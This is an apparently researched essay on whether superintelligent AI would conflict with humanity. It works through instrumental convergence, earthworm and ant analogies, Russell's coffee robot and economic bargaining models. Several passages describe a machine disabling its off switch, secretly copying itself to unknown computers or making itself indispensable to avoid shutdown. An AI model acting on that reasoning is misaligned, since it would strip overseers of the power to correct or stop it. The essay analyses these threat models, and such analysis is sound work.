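# Would superintelligent machines come into conflict with humans, and how early would it begin?

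## What is being asked, and what would count as conflict?

Researchers and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether machines far more capable than humans would come into conflict with us. Some think such machines would ignore us, as we ignore earthworms, because a mind that far ahead would have little interest in the things we want. Others reply that conflict would start long before the machines were that far ahead, while they still depended on things that humans control and humans could still switch them off.

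This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. People use "conflict" to mean several different things, and the two camps often have different machines in mind, so a few definitions have to come first.

### The machines, and how far ahead they are

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Machines beat humans at particular tasks long ago, but excelling in one domain doesn't meet this definition. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reports that Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was already pointing to chess programs that could defeat some of the best players. Those programs could do nothing except play chess.

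A superintelligent mind could also lack the power to win a conflict. Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, imagined the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal human brain power, and thought that we could probably slip it into the Thames one night and sleep soundly afterwards. Judging who would win therefore requires a measure of power. Here that measure is the capability gap, which is how far the machines' ability to achieve their aims exceeds that of humanity acting together.

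Warwick himself tended to run the two together. Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book on machine takeover, complained that he mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. On that usage it is close to a tautology that the more intelligent side ends up on top. Andrew also had a useful thought about what belongs on the human side of the scale. The right comparison, he wrote, sets a breakaway faction of machines against human brains working with the machines that stayed loyal, and on that comparison he found a takeover rather less likely. "Humanity acting together" should therefore include humanity's tools. (It is a generous standard in another way, since humans seldom do act together. The gap between the machines and whichever humans actually resisted them could be a good deal wider.)

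Two ranges of the capability gap come up often in this debate. Near parity is the range in which each side could do the other serious harm and neither is sure to win. Humans might be somewhat stronger or somewhat weaker than the machines in this range. Overwhelming superiority is a gap so large that humans can neither stop the machines nor set them back in any way that matters to them.

The last term, misaligned, describes a machine whose goals differ from those that its developers intended or that humans would accept. Such a machine need not be hostile. Its goals might be odd but harmless, or they might be disastrous for humans even though the machine bears them no ill will. An aligned machine may still be used in a conflict, because its owners may direct it against other people. Warwick described a missile system intelligent enough to fire before the enemy does, and a war between two such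 systems in which humans are the pawns. As long as each system serves its own government, though, that is a war among humans with new weapons, whereas this report is about conflict between machines and humanity.

### Three ways to lose a bakery

Suppose a city digs up a street for six months to lay a sewer, and a bakery there goes out of business because customers stop coming. Nobody on the digging crew has anything against the baker. This is harm by indifference, in which an agent damages another party as a side effect, without acting against it.

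Or perhaps another bakery opened across the road, and the street did not have enough customers for two. That is competition, in which two parties want the same limited thing, whether or not either acts against the other.

Or perhaps the newcomer persuaded the landlord to end the old baker's lease. That would be conflict, even without violence, because at least one party is acting to defeat, disable or dispossess the other.

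The old baker is ruined in every version and may not care much which one happened. The versions differ in what they assume about whoever did the damage. A rough test is whether that party would have acted the same way if the old baker had not been there. The city would still have laid its sewer, and the new baker would still have wanted customers, but nobody would have plotted to cancel the old baker's lease. The test does not settle every case, because a price cut can be ordinary competition or an attempt to bankrupt a rival, and the two may look identical from outside.

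Much the same distinctions apply to machines. Andrew observed that cars frequently kill people but "do not apparently premeditate such acts", and that the fate of cars remains tied to ours. The idea of machines that could plan a campaign and carry on without their makers seemed to him the new part of Warwick's warning. He believed that Warwick was premature in picturing an imminent and deliberate takeover. He worried more about mundane harms that involve no enemy, such as side effects that people play down because the short-term benefits are so attractive, or a hidden bug in a system that everybody relies on.

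The roboticist Hans Moravec described a form of competition without a fight. In a 1995 interview on record at Elon University, he predicted that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He thought machine intelligence would then gently eliminate humans, while remembering us kindly as its creator. It is unclear how a species could be eliminated gently, but robots could take people's jobs without any hostile act if employers kept hiring whoever did the work best.

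People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether it counts as conflict. Someone who expects the machines to take no notice of us will say no, but may still expect enormous damage, since an agent that does not notice us has no reason to be careful around us. Someone who expects what Moravec expected about work can also say no and still believe that humans will lose their livelihoods. Someone who thinks humans will try to shut down machines that have a goal to finish should say yes, even if the machines never act first, because conflict requires only one party to act against the other, and that party could be us.

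### Conflict with superintelligence, and conflict on the way to it

Machines start out far weaker than humanity. If they ever become far stronger, they will pass through a period of near parity unless their capabilities jump past it. A conflict that broke out during that period would ordinarily be with machines that are not yet superintelligent. Conflict with superintelligence and conflict on the way to it are therefore separate possibilities, and either could happen without the other.

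Humans might fight machines roughly as capable as themselves, win, and never build anything stronger. That would be an early conflict, but not one with a superintelligence. Alternatively, the machines might behave well (or be too weak to do anything else) until they are far more capable than humans, and turn on humans only then.

If the earthworm comparison is sound, it rules out conflict with overwhelmingly superior machines, but it gives no reason to expect peace in the years before machines reach that point. Equally, showing that an early conflict is likely does not show that a superintelligence would bother to fight us. Both arguments could be right. An early conflict could also prevent a later one, because if humans lost while the two sides were nearly equal, there might be nobody able to oppose a superintelligence by the time one existed.

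Intelligence and power need not rise together. Warwick's superhuman at the bottom of the Thames was superintelligent but never came near parity with humanity. A superintelligent program running in a single building, with a guard at the power switch, might be in a similar position for a while. A very large number of machines with human abilities might get close to parity without any one of them being superintelligent. Conflict would thus ordinarily begin early, with machines short of superintelligence, but this is not true by definition. Near parity also does not guarantee a fight, since rivals of similar strength often do better by making a deal than by fighting.

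### The worry from 1863 to 2014

The idea that machines might displace humans is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter now known as "Darwin Among the Machines". Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, signed it "Cellarius", and his *Canterbury Pieces* reprints it. Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He gave no more specific date, but he said that no truly philosophic mind could doubt the outcome.

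Butler did not expect life under the machines to be unpleasant. Humans would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off tame than wild. The machines would have a practical reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He recognized that this reason would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought very remote. Despite this outlook, he ended by demanding "war to the death" at once and the destruction of every machine. He added that if this was already impossible, our servitude had already begun.

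By the definitions above, the letter is strange because its machines never attack anyone. The only conflict is one that humans would start, centuries early, against steam engines and watches.

It is hard to know how seriously to take it. Two years later, in another piece for the same newspaper, Butler rejected his own earlier view, attributing it to "a previous correspondent". He now wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as creatures and to expect them to triumph over mankind, because they are better understood as extra limbs of the human body. If that is right, humans and machines are not two sides that could come into conflict. When *Erewhon* came out in 1872 with three chapters on machines, Butler assured Charles Darwin in a letter (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*) that he had only meant to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

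In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He considered the obvious safeguard of turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even if that worked, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Elsewhere that year he wrote that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control, and he referred his readers to *Erewhon*.

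The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, described how machines could overtake humans. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often leave out that condition.

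Good is also the first of these writers whose argument bears on how long machines and humans might remain near each other in ability. He granted that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, since there are cheaper ways of making people. But he thought it fairly probable that, if someone could build one, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine. If he was right, machines might stay close to human ability only briefly. He was more definite about dates than Butler, but he was wrong. Superintelligence Record's *I. J. Good* lists among its failed predictions his judgment that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

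He later came to doubt that any of this was good news. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a short autobiography that Good wrote in 1998, when he was in his eighties. In it, Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared us to lemmings. His view was more about human rivalry than hostile machines, since people would hand over control because each country feared that another would get there first.

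Warwick, whose *March of the Machines* appeared in March 1997, is the clearest early example of someone who expected trouble when machines roughly matched human intelligence. In an accompanying article, he wrote that machines would at some point reach a level of intelligence comparable to ours, and that we must then be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. He also expected machines to go on to far surpass us, but in his account humans lose their place when the machines match us. This happens with surprisingly little fighting. We come to depend on networks we can no longer switch off, or on automatic defences we dare not switch off because an enemy is watching.

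Warwick gave several dates. In September 1995, according to Connor, he expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years, and thought machines could begin to take over by the end of the 21st century. He told the journalist Sharon Marshall that humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (October 1999), he said machine brains roughly as powerful as human ones were only 20 to 30 years away, or between 2019 and 2029. These forecasts are of different events, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but together they do not give a single year.

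Bostrom's 2014 book turned the worry into a systematic argument. Humans are dominant because our brains have a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way. Bostrom thought that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of this century, that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after, and that the results could be extremely good or as bad as extinction. He saw one advantage that the gorillas never had: "we get to make the first move". He meant that humans get to design the first machine and so choose the conditions from which an intelligence explosion would start, not that they should strike early, as Butler urged in 1863.

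## Does the comparison with earthworms show that there would be nothing to fight over?

The comparison is persuasive because few people have ever felt that they were competing with an earthworm. The argument is that two parties compete only if they want the same limited thing, and that they stop wanting the same things when one is vastly more able than the other. Humans want houses, salaries and electricity, while earthworms want damp soil and dead leaves. By this reasoning, a superintelligence would want things that we have no use for, because it would be at least as far above us as we are above worms, and so there would be nothing to compete over.

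The statement about competition is true by definition if the word means what it meant for the two bakeries. The argument then depends on whether a gap in ability stops the two sides from wanting the same things. Even if it does, a machine that wanted nothing we have could still ruin us through indifference, or act against us because we could stop it.

Some people who like the comparison grant that machines about as intelligent as humans might compete with us for electricity from the same power stations. They think this competition would fade as the machines moved on to sources of energy that humans can't tap and perhaps can't imagine. That is a large concession, because it puts any conflict in the period when machines and humans are about equally intelligent.

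### Ants in the valley

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a similar case with ants. In an interview for the consulting firm BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that superintelligent AIs will be interested mostly in each other, as frogs are in frogs and politicians in politicians. He said that you don't kill ants just because you are smarter than they are, and that all the ants in the world still weigh about as much as all the people. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017) also quotes him as expecting such machines to leave Earth, "march out to where the resources are" and colonise the Milky Way in a couple of million years.

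The physicist Stephen Hawking drew the opposite lesson from ants, in answers to Reddit users that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but will flood the region even if there is an anthill in it. Hawking thought an intelligence explosion might leave machines further above us in intelligence than we are above snails, and that we should worry even if they have no malice toward us.

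Schmidhuber and Hawking are both right about ants. Schmidhuber means all the world's ants, which do well enough alongside humans, while Hawking means a single nest flooded by a dam. Ants live nearly everywhere, so a single dam does little harm to ants as a whole. But nearly all humans live on the surface of one planet, where any machine we build will also start, so a single project there could harm most of us.

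Schmidhuber is less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He expects AIs to have many different goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans", and says that the availability of physical resources will help determine which AIs multiply. Machines competing for resources would have some reason to care who controls those resources.

### What a plough does to worms

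Ploughing greatly reduces the number of earthworms in a field, even though that isn't why farmers plough. In *Conventional tillage decreases the abundance and biomass of earthworms*, Briones and Schmidt (2017) pooled field studies from 40 countries that compared ploughed soil with less disturbed soil. They selected 215 papers published since 1950 and used the 165 that had the essential data and a sound comparison. Land that farmers did not till at all had on average 137% more earthworms than ploughed land, and 196% more by weight. This means ploughed land had a little over two fifths as many worms, and about a third of the weight.

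The way this happens is mundane. A conventional plough turns over the top 20 to 40 centimetres of soil to bury weeds and old stalks and give the seed a clean bed. The blade injures or kills some worms outright and leaves others on the surface for predators. It also wrecks the burrows of the species that dig vertically and buries their food. *Lumbricus terrestris*, a deep burrower, gained the most when farmers disturbed the soil less. (All this compares one kind of farming with another, so it can't tell us how many worms there would be if there were no farmers.)

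By the rough test from the bakeries, this is harm by indifference, since the farmer would plough the same way if the field had no worms. But the farmer and the worms do want some of the same things. Both use the top layer of soil, and in some places both use the same dead stalks, which farmers take away for other purposes and worms would otherwise eat. Briones and Schmidt found that worm numbers rose more under reduced tillage where farmers left the stalks on the field.

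Humans are far more capable than worms, but we still want soil because we have to eat. Our greater ability gave us uses for things that mean nothing to a worm, such as uranium, without removing our older wants. If machines follow the same pattern, they might learn to draw energy from sources we have never heard of and go on using power stations as well. They might also stop using power stations, and the comparison with worms doesn't show which they would do.

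People also depend on earthworms. *Earthworms contribute significantly to global food production* (Fonte, Hsieh and Mueller, 2023) estimates that worms contribute about 6.5% of the world's maize, rice, wheat and barley, or roughly 128 million metric tons a year, and about 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. The estimate is based on experiments, mostly in containers of soil with or without worms, in which worms raised plant growth by an average of 23.3%. That figure was then adjusted for the crop, the soil, the fertilizer and the number of worms in each part of the world. The estimate is rough because many of the experiments used unrealistically dense populations of worms, which the paper tries to correct for, and because the worm counts came overwhelmingly from Europe and eastern North America.

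Even if the true figure is half as large, humans have been killing most of the worms in their ploughed fields while relying on worms for a noticeable part of their grain. They have done this partly because they didn't know how much the worms contributed. People have ploughed for more than 4,000 years, but Fonte and colleagues believe theirs is the first attempt to estimate what any beneficial soil organism adds to the world's harvest. A superintelligence would presumably work out much sooner how much it relied on us.

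However, a machine might not go on depending on people. With enough robots it would need them less, just as a farmer with enough fertilizer needs worms less. In the experiments behind the estimate, worms raised plant growth by 19% where the soil received little nitrogen fertilizer. Where it received a lot, the gain was 8.5%, which the original analysts did not count as a clear effect.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

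Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, uses animals other than worms and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with broad abilities rather than skill at one task.) He thinks that powerful agents with clashing goals usually settle into one of three peaceful arrangements. In mutualism, each side gets something from the other, as humans and bees do. In avoidance, each finds it easier to keep out of the other's way, as when a swimmer who meets a jellyfish swims off rather than trying to exterminate jellyfish. The third arrangement is indifference, which is how humans treat plankton.

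Even natural enemies can benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to find rodents.

Brennan-Marquez then argues that catastrophe makes up a small share of all relationships between species, so without a reason to think machines are different, we should expect a small share of catastrophes from them too. But most pairs of species, such as giraffes and sardines, never interact, so counting them is little help in predicting what happens when a stronger species moves in. A count restricted to species that live where humans want to farm or build would show a much larger share of catastrophes. He partly concedes this when he notes that human indifference has left many rainforest species considerably worse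 off.

He also concedes that if the machine were indifferent to us, everything would depend on its goals. A machine whose goal was to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilization, but he thinks we might never notice one whose goal was to master the game of Go exhaustively. We therefore need to know which goals are safe in this way, and we can't learn that by counting species.

### What no worm has ever done

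Humans differ from worms in at least three ways that matter for conflict. Worms did not build us, can't switch us off, and can't build something else that could.

Having built the machines ought to give us an advantage that worms never had with humans. Conitzer, in *Ant-Aligned Humans*, imagines that ants had been able to align humans with their interests, and asks how they could have done it. He worries that a superintelligence will have options that we could not have dreamed of and that our concepts barely fit. Ants might have thought to forbid us to step on nests, but they would hardly have thought to mention dams. The maker's advantage is real, but it is limited by the maker's ability to foresee what the machine could do.

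If a machine is misaligned, the human power to switch it off makes conflict more likely. An agent can safely ignore creatures that can't affect it, but people who can switch it off could end its plans within hours.

Humans could still build a rival to the first superintelligence after it had grown too strong for them to stop. The people who built it would still have their factories and their knowledge, and they might build a second one with different goals. The second could threaten the first even though humans alone could not. Unlike humans dealing with earthworms, the first machine would therefore have a reason to keep an eye on us, or to do something worse, long after we had stopped being a direct threat.

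### What almost any goal calls for

Saying that a machine wants something means here only that it picks actions that tend to bring about some outcome, whatever goes on inside it. There is a general argument that machines with very different wants would still come to want some of the same things, and that humans have many of those things.

The argument begins with the idea that a designed machine could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. Whatever that goal is, the machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, and usually if it has more energy, computers and materials. A machine clever enough to plan will work this out and pursue those means too, unless the effort outweighs the benefit, even if nobody designed it to pursue them. According to Tegmark, Hawking gave the argument in a few lines and credited it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.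 Bostrom calls the general point instrumental convergence.

Goals that seem compatible can still conflict when resources are limited. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

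An example with invented numbers shows why staying switched on suits so many goals. Suppose a machine can bring about any one of ten outcomes if it keeps running, and switching it off leads to one other outcome. Suppose also that we know nothing about its goal, so each of the eleven outcomes is equally likely to be the one that serves the goal best. Staying on is then the better choice for ten goals out of eleven. If extra resources put a hundred outcomes within reach, it is the better choice for 100 out of 101. This example should not persuade anyone by itself, because developers train machines towards particular goals instead of choosing goals at random, and the calculation leaves out any disadvantages to the machine of staying on.

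The Go-playing machine now seems less harmless, because a peaceful goal can still be insatiable, meaning that more resources would always help achieve it. Go has far more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a machine trying to master the game exhaustively could always use another computer.

A machine with an insatiable goal could have a reason to take the Earth's resources even though the sun puts out vastly more energy than our planet holds and there are plenty of asteroids to mine. It could use all of these, and it has a reason to take anything that yields more than the taking uses up. The living world contains usable energy and matter, some of it in human bodies. Even if the machine took only sunlight, we would not be safe, because the Earth would freeze if the machine surrounded the sun with collectors and kept the energy for itself.

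Schmidhuber's departing machines raise the same difficulty, because they would need materials to build their ships. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that Schmidhuber never asked how an AI could get even more of what it wanted, as efficiently as possible. That guess may be unfair to him, but the question is the right one to ask about an insatiable machine, and the answer is not obviously that it would go somewhere else.

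A common objection is that this projects human vices onto machines. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* traces the urge to destroy rivals to natural selection, which shaped humans and gorillas but not AI. When a biologist raised a similar objection with Hawking, he agreed that a designed machine need not have the drives of an evolved animal, but answered that it would probably come to seek survival and resources as a step towards whatever goal it did have. The objection works against anyone who expects machines to enjoy power, but not against the argument that they would seek it as a means to other goals, which they could do without enjoying it.

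Competition among machines might also bring selection back in. According to an account from Claremont McKenna College, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, expects that superintelligences would compete with one another and that those able to grab the most resources would win. If so, it would not matter much that most machines had modest goals, since the greedy ones would end up with nearly everything. But this requires machines that already spread without our permission. Until then, people decide which systems to copy and which to scrap, so the process is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Like breeders, people make mistakes, but they would generally avoid copying systems that harm them.

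### The contest over the off switch

A machine might find energy or land elsewhere, but it can't escape human interference as easily if it still runs on computers that humans own. This gives humans and machines something to fight over that people and worms don't have.

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. The robot has no instinct for self-preservation, but it can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to deal with anyone who might interfere. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only task is to make paper clips. Ousting humans would help preserve the machine, because humans have an "unfortunate knack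 for switching off machines".

Humans' reasons for starting a conflict matter at least as much as the machine's. People who discovered that a powerful machine was misaligned would want to disable it, and they would be right to. A machine that foresaw this would have a reason to take away their ability to disable it before they used it, and people who foresaw that would have a reason to act sooner. Conflict could arise this way even if neither side wanted the other's food, fuel or building materials. Clearing up misunderstandings might not prevent it, because each side may understand the other perfectly.

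This motive is a weak cause of conflict while the machine can't stop humans from switching it off. It becomes serious near parity, when humans could still shut the machine down but it might be able to prevent them. Once the machine is overwhelmingly superior, the switch no longer works, and the only remaining threat is a possible rival. So people who expect early trouble and later calm have a point, but the calm would come from our having lost the power to interfere and would have little to do with the machine's growing indifference to electricity.

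A machine could take away that power without killing anyone. It could copy itself to computers that nobody knew about, or make itself so useful that switching it off would be ruinous, which is roughly how Warwick imagined humans losing their place. But either would leave humans unable to correct a machine whose goals they would reject.

Russell thinks that designers can remove the motive. He proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, and that it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by watching what people choose. A machine like this gains from having an off switch, because a human who reaches for the switch is telling the machine that it is about to do something wrong.

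The robot has less reason to leave the switch alone as it becomes more certain that its plan is good, as an invented example shows. Suppose it gives the plan an 80% chance of being good for people, which would gain 10 points, and a 20% chance of being bad, which would lose 20. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 8 minus 4, or 4 points. If it leaves the switch alone and humans stop only bad plans, it expects 8 points. Leaving the switch alone remains the better choice until people mistakenly block half of its good plans. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the plan is good, it expects 9.7 points from going ahead and 9.9 from leaving the switch alone, so mistakenly blocking only about 2% of good plans is enough to remove the advantage of leaving the switch alone.

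Russell's proposal therefore depends on the machine never becoming completely certain about human values. It also assumes that designers can give a machine the purpose of serving those values. A misaligned machine doesn't have that purpose, so uncertainty about human values will not make it defer to them. Russell's article is best read as a plan for avoiding the contest, and it gives no reason to think that machines built some other way would avoid it.

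### Machines that do not want everything

Grace doubts that the machines people build will pursue their goals far enough to make any of this happen. She points out that much of the argument about means rests on an unstated assumption that a machine always does whatever best serves its goal. Real systems fall somewhere along a range. She puts a thermostat at one end, followed by a cleverer one that might also open and close the windows. At the far end is a system that upgrades your house, buys research, influences your culture and builds a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

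Few customers want a system that would build a mining empire. If such systems are as dangerous as people fear, she argues, they should also cause smaller kinds of trouble for their owners, which gives companies a reason to build something tamer. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the firm's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way.

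This seems right about what customers want, but it is less certain that they will get it. Grace was writing in August 2022, and companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such agents are valuable partly because they can get around obstacles that nobody listed in advance. We have to find out by experiment whether they also treat their own supervisors as obstacles, because market demand can't settle that question.

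She also observes that many goals are short-term or easy to satisfy. For example, a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better chess. This is a good reply to the argument about energy and matter but a weaker one to the argument about the switch. The coffee robot's goal is about as short-term and modest as a goal can be, and the robot still can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off first.

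Her best point, to my mind's eye of any sceptical reader, is about cost.

Grace says that taking over the universe would probably help her find good romance if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable as a step towards almost any human goal. A machine might find it easier, but the general argument doesn't establish how much easier. She adds that the same reasoning would imply that corporations will destroy the world. Corporations have powers that no individual has and pursue goals that are not quite ours, yet we more or less keep them under control. There may be good reasons why machines are different, but the argument has to include them. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no way to conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

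Brennan-Marquez makes the related point that greater capability would make it easier for a machine to eliminate us, but also easier to avoid us or cooperate with us, so he sees no reason to expect more elimination. Capability alone doesn't decide the matter, but the balance between these options could still shift as they all get easier. He also relies on the fact that desperate groups fight back, which makes destroying them difficult and risky. That protects humans if machines are about as powerful as we are, but does very little if machines are overwhelmingly superior.

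In a last example, again with invented numbers, a machine has a modest goal that it will certainly achieve if it keeps running, and humans have a 10% chance of switching it off. It could try to overpower them first, but if it fails, they will certainly switch it off. Trying makes sense only if its chance of success is above 90%, so a machine about as powerful as humans would normally leave them alone. If humans are alarmed and have a 70% chance of switching it off, trying makes sense if its chance of success is above 30%. If the machine is so far ahead that humans can't switch it off, it gains nothing by overpowering them, because it will achieve its goal anyway.

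An insatiable machine faces a different sum. If its goal is worth a million times more with all of our resources than without them, and the value keeps rising in proportion, then a chance of success slightly better than one in a million is enough, and being far ahead only makes the attempt safer. (Many goals would fall in between, because extra resources would always help but would help less and less.)

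The comparison with a person walking past an earthworm fits a machine that is overwhelmingly superior to humans and has a modest goal. Such a machine might still guard against a rival that humans could build, but it would leave our land and power stations alone because its goal requires so little. An equally intelligent machine with an insatiable goal would not leave them alone.

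## Would far stronger machines leave humans alone, trade with them or displace them?

An insatiable machine that could take everything humans have might still get more by trading with them. A farmer who wants as much wheat as possible doesn't eat the oxen that pull his plough. Some economists think the same incentive would protect humans from far stronger machines, but it stopped protecting oxen once tractors could do their work.

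### Hot dogs and horses

The case for trade usually starts from comparative advantage, the rule that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates the rule with an example before arguing that people expect too much of it. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

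Even if a superintelligence were better than humans at mining zinc, it might leave the mining to them so that it could spend its time on something more valuable.

Yudkowsky objects that these calculations include only hours of work. The Sylvanians need food and somewhere to live, but neither is in the calculations, so they survive however little their hot dogs are worth. Real workers have to earn enough to live on. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

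*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) also uses the example of horses. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Nobody fought a war against horses. Fewer foals were born each year, and a horse might not have noticed any other change.

Mohseni reports that the economics writer Noah Smith argues that plentiful, well-paid human work could survive because the total amount of AI is limited. But Smith concedes that if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable. This is a large exception, because data centres already turn energy into computing.

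### When trade would be enough

Mohseni's paper models how useful humans would have to be to machines for a deal to leave us no worse off than before AI. Most writers on bargaining between humans and machines use an easier test, comparing a deal with war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the machine can make failure very painful for us, we may accept a peaceful agreement that still leaves us worse off than if we had never built it.

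In the model, humans and the machine divide a fixed stock of resources. The machine's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without any human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need us. Humans need some share of the resources, h, to live as well as they did before AI. (AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, so h is less than the whole.)

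Suppose the machine doesn't care about humans at all. If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces θ of its full output. If it leaves humans a share x and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x. It therefore gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while humans are better off than before only if x is more than h. Both can be true only if

θ < 1 − h.

Human labour and institutions need some minimum share to keep running at all. If that minimum is larger than h, it replaces h in the formula.

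Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only a quarter of them, so trade can be enough only while the machine's independence is below 0.75. A machine that could produce 70% of its full output alone would do better to give humans that quarter and produce 75%, but one that could produce 80% alone would lose output by doing so.

The machine's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because it multiplies what the machine gets with and without us by the same factor. A machine a million times as productive would still pay us properly if it needed us enough. The arrangement ends when the machine no longer needs us enough, which might happen once AI can do all human work and robots can build and repair the computers.

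Even then, humans may not get a good deal when one is possible. A machine with all the bargaining power would offer us only enough to make us accept and keep working. If failed talks would leave us with half of what we had before AI, it could offer little more than that half. On one path that Mohseni computed, where humans needed a third of the resources, trade could in principle have worked until independence reached about 0.67. But it stopped keeping humans above their old standard at about 0.34, because the machine's bargaining power had grown.

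Competition between machines for human partners would raise our share only to 1 − θ, which shrinks to nothing as they stop needing us. Competition among humans would lower our share. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have got without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls what the machine depends on and stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92, even if the machine cares nothing for the elite. By the time independence reaches 0.5, the rest of the population stays better off only if the machine cares about them a great deal, so humanity could do well on average while most people did badly.

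The other thing that might make an uncaring machine pay is fear of the damage we could do. Measure that damage, γ, as a fraction of the machine's full output. A fully independent machine will accept a deal that leaves us as well off as before only if γ is greater than h. In the illustration, we would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. If we could destroy 30% today and its output then grew tenfold while our capacity for damage stayed the same, the figure would be 3%. (That is close to what overwhelming superiority means here.)

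Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy. Mohseni thinks such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Without either, the partnership can end. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do what it had needed the mitochondrion for. As an example of control, humans decide how domestic animals breed. Butler thought we might be content to live like that under machines, but people don't usually call such an arrangement a partnership.

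### Taxed by a machine

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2026) is much more hopeful about selfish machines, though he accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. His machine gives no weight to human welfare and always wants more. It wants zinc to make paper clips, and humans own the zinc.

If humans would lose less by punishing a theft than from the theft itself, the machine will buy the zinc. Thompson then assumes humans lack that power and asks what else might restrain the machine.

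Competition between machines might keep them from taking everything people produce. If several equally strong machines each control a territory, people who lose everything in one territory can move some of their production to another. A machine that thinks ahead would take only a little every year so that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

If there is only one machine, or the machines collude, people have nowhere to go. Thompson thinks this machine would tax them, because it would have a stake in everything they will ever produce, and people who lose all they make will stop making it. Suppose, for illustration, that taking everything yields 100 units of zinc this year and 20 in every later year, while a tax yields 60 every year. By taxing, the machine gives up 40 units this year and gains 40 in each later year. In Thompson's account, the machine taxes if it values next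 year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. He expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and he warns that building short-sighted AIs as a safety measure could backfire.

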